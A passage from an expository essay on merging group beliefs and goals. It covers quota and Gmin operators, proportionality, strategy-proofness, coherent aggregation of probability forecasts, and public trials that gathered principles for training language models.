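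Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Quota and Gmin Merging Operators*, describe two families of rules that pass by design:

- **Quota operators** accept every allowed outcome that fully satisfies at least k members, unless some outcome satisfies everyone, in which case they keep only such outcomes. For the co-owners, a quota of 1 leaves 1111 and 0000, a quota of 2 leaves 1111, and a quota of 3 leaves nothing. To avoid an empty result, a group can use the highest quota that leaves something, which usually amounts to adding up drastic distances.
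- **Gmin operators** apply leximin, which compares the smallest distances first. An outcome that fully satisfies somebody has a distance of zero, so it always beats one that fully satisfies nobody.

Gmin operators often leave fewer tied outcomes than quota operators. In one example with four members and three items, the outcomes 001, 100 and 101 each fully satisfy two members, so the highest workable quota leaves all three tied. With Hamming distance, Gmin picks 101 because the remaining two members are each at distance 1 from it, while the corresponding distances for 001 and for 100 are 1 and 2. The drawback is that Gmin gives priority to the best-served members, the opposite of leximax.

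Failing this test isn't always a fault. Everaere and colleagues imagine that John wants to eat sushi and then see a film, while Mary wants risotto and then the theatre. Sushi followed by the theatre may be a good compromise, but it contradicts a statement that both accept, "sushi if and only if a film". Neither of them cares about that link, and the co-owners probably don't care about the link between the court and the car park either. But the three workers who all opposed buying a safety guard would certainly care if the group bought it. A compiler who finds that the result contradicts a statement all the members accept should therefore ask them whether that statement matters to them.

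### Does a cohesive minority get its share?

In *Proportional Belief Merging*, Haret, Lackner and colleagues (2019) looked for rules between those that follow the majority and those that protect the worst-served member. In their example, a group must choose exactly four of eight items. Three members want the same four items, and the fourth member wants the other four. Since the majority is three times as large, a proportional result would contain three of its items and one of the minority's.

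| Majority's items / minority's items | Distance of each majority member | Distance of the minority member | Total distance | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 3 / 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6.50 |
| 2 / 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 6.00 |
| 1 / 3 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 4.83 |
| 0 / 4 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 2.08 |

The smallest total gives the majority everything, and leximax splits the items equally. The last column uses *Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV), a rule for electing committees. For each member, the first wanted item in the set counts 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and the fourth ¼, and the set with the highest total wins. The majority's fourth item would add 3 × ¼ = 0.75, but the minority's first adds 1, so the minority gets one item.

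PAV conflicts with the merging postulates because it counts what members want and ignores what they don't want. Suppose there is no constraint and the only person with a view wants a pool but no court. PAV rates "a pool" and "a pool and a court" equally, but the postulates require the pool alone. Haret and colleagues proved that any rule has this fault if its scores depend only on how many wanted items an outcome contains and how many items it contains in total. PAV also favours long lists, which can violate equal treatment of two members. Adding a penalty for length fixes the second fault but not the first. Neither fault occurs if every allowed outcome contains the same number of items, as in a committee of fixed size.

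Another of their rules, *harmonic Hamming*, applies the same decreasing values to every item on which a member agrees with the result, including items that both reject. It satisfies all nine merging postulates. For the co-owners, it selects the court alone or the car park alone. Each scores 6.67, compared with 6.5 for 0111 and 6 for the full plan.

But counting shared rejections changes what a "share" means. Suppose three members want six items, a fourth wants two others, and the group must again choose four. If only wanted items count, the proportional result gives the majority three items and the minority one. If all agreement counts, the minority should agree with the result on a quarter of the eight items, which is two. The group can achieve this by choosing four of the majority's six items, because the minority also rejected the other two. The minority then has its share but gets nothing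 it wanted. Haret and colleagues proved that no rule that always gives a consistent result can be proportional in both senses. Counting only wanted items seems better for a list of projects, while counting all agreement makes more sense for beliefs, where denying a claim is as much a view as accepting it.

As a rough check, a compiler can compare each like-minded subgroup's share of the group with the fraction of items on which it agrees with the result. Member 3 is a quarter of the co-owners, so his share would be one item in four. He agrees with the full plan on no items, with 0111 on one, and with a single project on three. The formal conditions cover only simple cases in which different subgroups want entirely different items, so in other cases a low figure is a warning, not proof of unfairness. *Simulating Multiwinner Voting Rules in Judgment Aggregation* (Chingoma, Endriss and de Haan,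 2022) extends proportionality to judgment aggregation.

A group that checks whether everyone is equally far from the result should also check that no other outcome dominates it. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) studies a rule, MaxEq, that minimises the largest difference between two members' distances. For the co-owners, 0011 reduces that difference to zero, since every distance is 2. But 0010, the same car park without the rent increase, dominates it.

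### Does the answer survive small changes?

The co-owners' full plan is fragile. It stops winning if any one of these rises: the exponent from 1 to 1.3, the rent's weight from 1 to 1.6, or member 3's weight from 1 to 1.4. Nobody had a strong reason for setting them to 1. The plan still wins with drastic distance, but that is little evidence of robustness given the three failures.

Another check is to leave out one member at a time. The total distance still favours the full plan without member 3 or without member 4. Without member 1, the full plan's total is 5, and a single project wins with 4. The same happens without member 2. Leximax switches from a single project to the full plan when member 3 is left out. If a group interviewed only some of its members, this check gives some idea of how much the result depends on who was interviewed.

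The list of items also needs testing, since asking about "higher rent" and "higher monthly payments" separately was enough to overturn the full plan. Haret and colleagues propose a related condition for cases where two names turn out to mean the same thing. A group could add a rule that the two always agree, or replace one name with the other throughout. The condition requires every result of the first method to also be a result of the second. The standard postulates do not guarantee this, so a compiler should look for duplicates before merging and run the calculation again after removing them.

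When the answer changes, part of it often stays the same. The full plan, 0111 and the two single projects all include a court or a car park. In the earlier three-reviewer case, the total, leximax and leximin gave different results for the second and third papers, but the first was accepted under all three. A solver can find these shared parts by checking, for each setting, whether any winning set leaves out a given statement. The group can then adopt what holds under every setting it considers reasonable, and discuss the rest.

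### Gaining by overstating a view

Suppose the co-owners add up squared distances. If everyone is honest, a single project at the present rent wins with 10, ahead of 12 for 0111. Member 1 doesn't mind whether the rent rises, but he could claim to insist on a higher rent. His reported distance from a single project then grows from 2 to 3, and the scores change:

| Outcome | Honest score | Score after member 1's false report | Member 1's true distance |
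|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 or 0100 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| 0111 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 1111 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The owners now build both the court and the car park. Member 1 has gained an item by demanding something he doesn't care about, and member 3's distance has risen from 1 to 3. The same lie would fail under leximax, because the winners would be a court or a car park with a needless rent increase, which leaves member 1 no closer to what he wants. If the owners add plain distances, no single owner can get closer to what he wants by making a false report. Members 1 and 2 already get everything they want, and member 4 is as close as the chairman's rule permits. Member 3 cannot change the result, because the other three members' distances add up to 1 for the full plan and 5 for a single project. His report can shift that gap of 4 by at most 3, the number of items on which the two outcomes differ.

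However, plain addition is not safe from manipulation in general. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, describe three friends planning a holiday. Marie would accept a short stay at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both the mountains and the sea. Alain would accept a short trip to the mountains or a long one to the sea, and Pierre a short stay at home or a long trip to the sea. The short stay at home, the short mountain trip and the long trip to the sea tie for the lowest total Hamming distance, which is 1. Marie dislikes the long trip to the sea. If she hides her willingness to take a long trip to both places, the distance between the sea trip and her reported wishes rises from 1 to 2. The sea trip's total then rises to 2, and only the two plans she likes remain.

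Whether a rule resists such lies depends on what counts as a gain. Everaere and colleagues use three measures:

- The member is satisfied if the result includes at least one outcome he accepts. By this measure Marie gains nothing, because she was satisfied already.
- The member is satisfied only if he accepts every outcome in the result. Marie gains, because her lie removes the one she dislikes.
- His satisfaction is the share of the resulting outcomes that he accepts. Marie's rises from two thirds to one.

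Quota operators are *strategy-proof* under all three, meaning that no member can gain by lying. Whether the result includes an outcome depends on how many members accept it, so a member who lies can only withdraw support from outcomes he likes or support ones he dislikes. The version that uses the highest workable quota is also strategy-proof under all three. Gmin operators are not strategy-proof in general, and neither are most other merging operators, even under very restrictive assumptions.

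These measures count only full acceptance, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose two owners want 1111, two want 0010, and a fifth wants 0000. The highest workable quota is 2, and 1111 and 0010 tie. The fifth owner can vote tactically for the lesser evil by claiming to want 0010, which then wins. He accepts neither outcome, so he gains nothing by any of the three measures, but he has avoided the risk of an outcome at distance 4 rather than 1. Member 1's false demand for a higher rent doesn't count as a gain by these measures either.

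### An impossibility theorem for merging

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, proved a version of Arrow's theorem for members who rank all the outcomes instead of only dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. They consider rules that choose the best allowed outcomes according to a single group ranking, and impose three conditions:

- *Standard domain*: a member may rank any three outcomes in any way.
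- *Pareto*: if every member ranks one outcome above another, so does the group.
- *Independence*: the group's choice between two outcomes depends only on how members rank those two.

Any such rule has a dictator, one member whose preferred outcomes always include the group's choice. The theorem doesn't apply if members report only which outcomes they accept, because they cannot express every ranking of three outcomes that way.

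Rules that add up members' ranks, or compare them by a maximum, avoid having a dictator by violating independence. Suppose X ranks a above b above c, Y ranks b above a above c, and each outcome gets 2, 1 or 0 points for its place. Then a and b tie at 3. If Y moves a below c, b wins by 3 to 2, although neither member has changed their mind about whether a is better than b. If Y really preferred a to c, Y has gained by lying, and exaggeration of this kind will sometimes work in any group that uses such a rule.

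### How much protection complexity gives

Under the premise-based procedure, the result is easy to compute, but deciding whether a member can manipulate it by lying is NP-complete. Conati, Niskanen and colleagues proved in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* that the manipulation problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the Kemeny, Slater, MaxHamming, Young and Dodgson rules. It is equally hard to decide whether an outsider could get the result he wants by bribing a limited number of members.

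This protection is weak because it concerns the worst case. Conati and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for lies. It picks a false report that could produce the result the manipulator wants, then checks whether an equally good result would lack what the manipulator wants. If so, it rules out that report and others that would fail for the same reason, then tries again. For four yes/no items, a simpler search is enough because a member can report only 65,535 different sets of acceptable combinations.

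A compiler can run the same search before the group adopts a rule, using plausible views for the members. If the search finds lies that would benefit a member, the group can choose another rule or keep the reports secret until everyone has submitted one. Secrecy helps because member 1's false demand benefits him only if he can guess what the others will say. It might have gained him nothing if the owners had been using leximax or the others had reported different wishes.

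## Trials with real groups

Most of the evidence from real people concerns forecasts, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. Nobody can check a goal this way, so researchers who run trials on combining goals have to rely on what people say about the result.

### Finding the nearest coherent forecasts

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if one assignment of probabilities to all possible states of the world could produce it. People's estimates are often incoherent. For example, they may rate "p and q" as more likely than q alone, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) proposes the *coherent approximation principle*, which replaces a panel's estimates with the coherent set that has the smallest sum of squared differences from them. Judges may skip questions, and the sum includes only the estimates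 they give.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges. The last two columns show what the plain average and the principle make of their answers:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Plain average | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| q | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
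| p and q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Chris's mistake carries over into the plain average, which makes "p and q" more likely than q. The smallest repair moves both numbers to their midpoint. If all three judges had been coherent and had answered the same questions, their average would also have been coherent, and the principle would not have changed it. When judges skip questions, the averages can be incoherent even if each judge is coherent.

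A group could also correct Chris's probabilities before averaging. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) compares three procedures: correcting each person's probabilities and then combining them, combining first and then correcting, and doing both at once. The last two give the same answer when distance is measured by squared differences and everyone answers the same questions. Correcting Chris first changes his 0.00 and 0.60 to 0.30 each, and the averages become 0.20 for q and 0.17 for "p and q".

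The correction also makes the forecasts more accurate by lowering their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). This works because the coherent sets form a convex region that contains every possible combination of outcomes, and moving from a point outside a convex region to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every point inside. In the example, the total squared error falls by 0.18 if q is true and p is false, and by about 0.014 in each of the other three cases.

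This guarantee does not hold for yes/no answers, because the allowed combinations are separate points. The co-owners' combination, 1110, was forbidden, and the nearest allowed one was 1111. If the right combination had been 0100, this repair would have taken them from two wrong answers to three.

Finding the nearest coherent set exactly is NP-hard. Predd and colleagues therefore divide the forecasts into small groups about linked events, such as p, q, and "p and q", and correct one group at a time until the forecasts stop changing. This ensures coherence only within each group. Suppose a panel gives each of three companies a 50% chance of making a profit and each pair a 0% chance of both making one. The forecasts for any two companies are coherent, but the forecasts for all three are not, because three mutually exclusive outcomes cannot each have a probability of 50%.

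### What five panels gained

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five existing sets of forecasts. The judges were business students forecasting share prices, students forecasting economic indicators, basketball fans forecasting two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answering questions about property and pollution. Each judge estimated the probability of 34 events, 24 of them compound events such as "p and not q". The table gives the average Brier scores:

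| Panel | Judges | Original estimates | Each judge corrected separately | Plain average | Coherent aggregate | Reduction from plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 | 14% |
| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 3% |
| First game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 | 7% |
| Second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 3% |
| Property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 6% |

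The coherent aggregate was mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as the plain average, so the trials are useful for showing how much better it does. On four of the panels the gain was modest, and plain averaging accounted for most of the improvement over the original estimates. The shares panel gained more from coherence, probably because its questions drew on 30 basic events instead of 10. Its judges had fewer questions in common, so plain averaging had fewer estimates to combine for each question.

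Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The students' original estimates about shares and property were worse than that, and even the coherent aggregate for shares was only slightly better than 0.25.

The results are also less favourable on a second measure, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. The coherent aggregate beat the plain average on four panels and tied on the fifth. But correcting each judge separately did better than combining the judges on every panel except the shares panel.

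The method processed the 1,598 share forecasts in about ten seconds, while Osherson and Vardi's earlier program needed hours. A later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), emphasises that experts can choose which events to assess. A group using the method therefore doesn't have to press members for opinions they don't have.

Wang and colleagues applied coherent approximation to a much larger group, about 16,000 people who gave nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), they gave more weight to judges who seemed more credible, which significantly improved accuracy without taking much longer. *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* reports further gains on the same data from adding fixed constraints and correcting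 for psychological bias in the estimates. Both papers compare their results with unweighted coherent approximation, so these gains are in addition to any from coherence itself.

### Giving coherent judges more weight

One sign of a judge's credibility is how little correction their answers need. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measure a judge's incoherence ι as the straight-line distance between the original and the corrected estimates. One way to turn this into a weight is

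weight = e^(−βι)

where β sets how heavily the group penalises incoherence. At β = 0, everyone counts equally. In the three-judge example, ι is 0 for Alice and Bob and 0.42 for Chris. Chris's weight is therefore 0.65 at β = 1 and about 0.01 at β = 10. If the group averages the corrected estimates with these weights, its probability for "p and q" falls from 0.17 to 0.15 and then to 0.10.

Karvetski and colleagues tested coherence weighting in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) and reported improvements of up to 30% over an equally weighted average. Collins and colleagues reanalysed their data, in which 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics. For example, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was, where the first two numbers should add up to the third.

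Coherence weighting cut the average absolute error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. This figure needs some caution because it is the best result from many combinations of formula, β and group size that the researchers tried on the same data. Equal weighting is also easy to beat on this measure, because when the answer is either true or false, averaging people's probabilities cannot bring the absolute error below the members' average. If two people give a true statement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, their errors average 0.3, and the error of their averaged probability is also 0.3.

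The method worked better when the researchers spread related statements out than when students saw them together. Collins and colleagues explain that students who see the statements together can make their numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. When the statements are far apart, students who know the answer remain coherent without trying, while the others tend to forget what they said, which makes it harder for them to be coherent. A compiler who wants to use coherence as a sign of knowledge should therefore not help members to be coherent while collecting their views.

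In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people received some of the probabilities in a story about two species of turtle and had to work out the others. Coherence weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%. But the correct answers followed from the rules of probability, so coherence was nearly the same as accuracy. The figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary forecasting.

In these experiments, the method also gave a high weight to four participants who answered 50% to everything. Their answers were coherent by accident, but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and in one version of the task, with the heaviest weighting, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25. Confident people who are wrong cause the same problem, because someone who is certain that Aldrin was the first person on the moon can be perfectly coherent.

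Coherence on one question was a weaker guide to accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student by their coherence on the other 59 topics, they found almost no reliable improvement for students who had seen related statements together. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein have since developed a separate questionnaire for measuring coherence. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (2025), they cite evidence that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate.

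Coherence weighting is much harder to justify for goals than for beliefs. Member 4's wishes break the chairman's rule by one item, so at β = 1 his weight would be 0.37, while each of the other owners would have a weight of 1. Holding beliefs that can't all be true is evidence of a mistake, but a member whose wishes can't all be met may only want several good things, and that is no reason to count his interests for less.

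### Splitting the group before combining

Averaging the beliefs of people who differ widely can produce a collective belief that supports none of their choices. Greene (2010), in *Collective belief models for representing consensus and divergence*, instead splits a population into like-minded collectives and combines beliefs only within each. The method, which Greene developed with Kniss and Luger, then looks for solutions that are Pareto optimal for the collectives, or that are Nash equilibria, in which no collective can do better by changing only its own choice. Greene reports that this works even where a single consensus model gives irrational results.

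In the earlier bet between A and B, both wanted to take part, but averaging their probabilities made the bet look bad. If a population of 50 people like A and 50 like B splits into two collectives, one for each type, each collective keeps its own probabilities and still favours the bet. The group then no longer overrules a preference that everyone shares. But that preference was a case of spurious unanimity, which is the kind of agreement a group has most reason to question, and clustering preserves it.

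Clustering also leaves the choice between collectives open. If members 1 and 2 of the block of flats form one collective and members 3 and 4 form another, adding distances within each collective gives the first the full plan and the second a tie between building nothing, building only a court and building only a car park. The owners can see their disagreement more clearly, but they still share one building and one rent. They would also have to decide how similar members of a cluster must be, since one large cluster brings back the single average and one cluster per person only reproduces the original profile.

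Still, the split can be useful when collectives can act separately. If the block had two courtyards, each collective might run its own.

### Public drafting of principles for a language model

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried something close to what Goertzel had in mind for AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then used the results to train a language model. The training method, Constitutional AI, has a model supervise itself using a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the many separate judgments of paid raters that other training methods use.

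The votes took place on Polis, an online tool that also groups participants who vote alike. Its consensus score for a statement multiplies together the shares of each opinion group that agree with it. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200:

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
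| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

X has more supporters, but Y has the higher score. For a fixed number of groups, multiplying the shares ranks statements in the same order as taking the geometric mean of the shares, which here is 0.42 for X and 0.70 for Y. The score therefore uses an ordinary average within each group, where each person counts equally, and a geometric mean across groups, where each group counts equally regardless of size.

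*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the 2023 process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern everyone. This is a fair concern about any vote, but selecting principles by the consensus score gives a small opinion group something close to a veto. This protects only minorities that the clustering detects. If 50 people object strongly to a rule but are spread evenly across both groups, they reduce each group's agreement by only about five percentage points, and the score doesn't measure how strongly they object.

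The score also does not ensure that the selected statements are consistent. Suppose each opinion group contains equal numbers of people who think like A, B and C, the three judges whose majorities contradicted each other. Then two thirds of each group support P, two thirds support Q, and two thirds support "not both P and Q". Each statement scores 0.44, so any threshold selects either all three, which are inconsistent, or none.

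According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers selected guidelines by the votes, then grouped and rewrote them into principles by hand. An editor can remove duplicates and reconcile contradictions at this stage, but can also change what people voted for. For example, if one person wants a chatbot never to give medical advice and another wants it to recommend seeing a doctor, an editor might combine these into "be careful with medical advice", which either of them could reject. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), four of the researchers transformed the public's input, so they, rather than the voters, settled the final wording.

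*Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own. This suggests that principles from the public can be good enough to train on. It is weaker evidence that the model behaved as the participants wanted, because, as *C3AI* points out, nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

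*C3AI* also reports a finding by Kundu and colleagues that models trained on a few general principles about the good of humanity were relatively harmless, but that more specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. A very short constitution may therefore prevent the worst results but not settle the cases on which people disagree.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a trial that began with an existing text, the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to read the whole Spec.

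To measure how close the Spec was to these views, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure is an average, so it does not show how the disagreement is distributed. Everyone might disagree with a fifth of the rankings, or a fifth of the people might disagree with all of them. If the figure counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would score 50%. The figure also depends on the model that does the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings.

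OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the text closer to the participants, in two ways:

- **An automated search.** A reasoning model examined the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker applied each revised version, and the search kept the changes that increased agreement with people's rankings.
- **A search led by a researcher.** Someone read through the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

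The automated search is a fairly direct version of Goertzel's idea, since it edits a text to bring it closer, on average, to what people want. OpenAI does not describe any penalty for length, so the search could keep adding exceptions to match the quirks of the particular participants. The researcher, reading by hand, noticed some things the search missed, such as an indirect sign of suicidal intent that participants cared about in one conversation. But reading everything by hand would not work for a much larger group.

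OpenAI's internal reviewers, not the participants, made the final decision. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. They also considered risks that could not be seen in rankings of single responses, such as the chance that a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Rules higher in the Spec's order of authority were harder to change. The review let OpenAI reject popular changes that conflicted with its other rules, but it also made the result less clearly a product of the group. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

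The trial also did not settle disagreements between participants. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that people shared and left the rest for future research. It mentions the possibility of offering several defaults that reflect different value systems. This would resemble Greene's separate collectives, and it suits a chatbot better than a block of flats because two users can have different chatbots. Separate defaults would not help with rules about what a model may do to people who are not using it.

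Participants also judged each response on its own. Someone might want a model to write erotica for adults and also to protect children, and notice the tension only when asked to choose a rule that covers both. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about how to combine conflicting goals than its size suggests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

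### How much of Goertzel's search these trials cover

None of these trials searches for a set that does well on all four of Goertzel's criteria. The table shows how each dealt with them:

| Trial | Consistency | Compactness | Closeness to members | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panels | The rules of probability, applied to linked events | Not a criterion | Squared differences from the estimates | Used afterwards to score the result |
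| Public drafting in 2023 | No formal test in the consensus score | Grouping by hand | Votes on separate statements | No separate measure |
| OpenAI's survey | Internal review | No stated measure | Agreement with people's rankings | Considered informally in the review |

The forecasting trials test the mathematics best, because they have an exact definition of consistency, an exact measure of distance, and outcomes to check the result against. But they leave out goals. The two trials with language models did combine goals, but people made the hardest choices without a stated rule, so another team could follow the same procedure and write a different text. The experiments with slates of statements measured length and closeness more carefully, but they allowed the statements to contradict one another.

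Starting with simple artificial agents, as Goertzel suggests, would be a practical way to test the whole search. Researchers could give the agents known goals and beliefs, vary the weights on the four criteria, and see how often the best set changes. To find out whether people would accept such a set, researchers would also have to show real group members the result next to simpler alternatives, such as a majority vote or one competent editor's draft, without revealing which was which.
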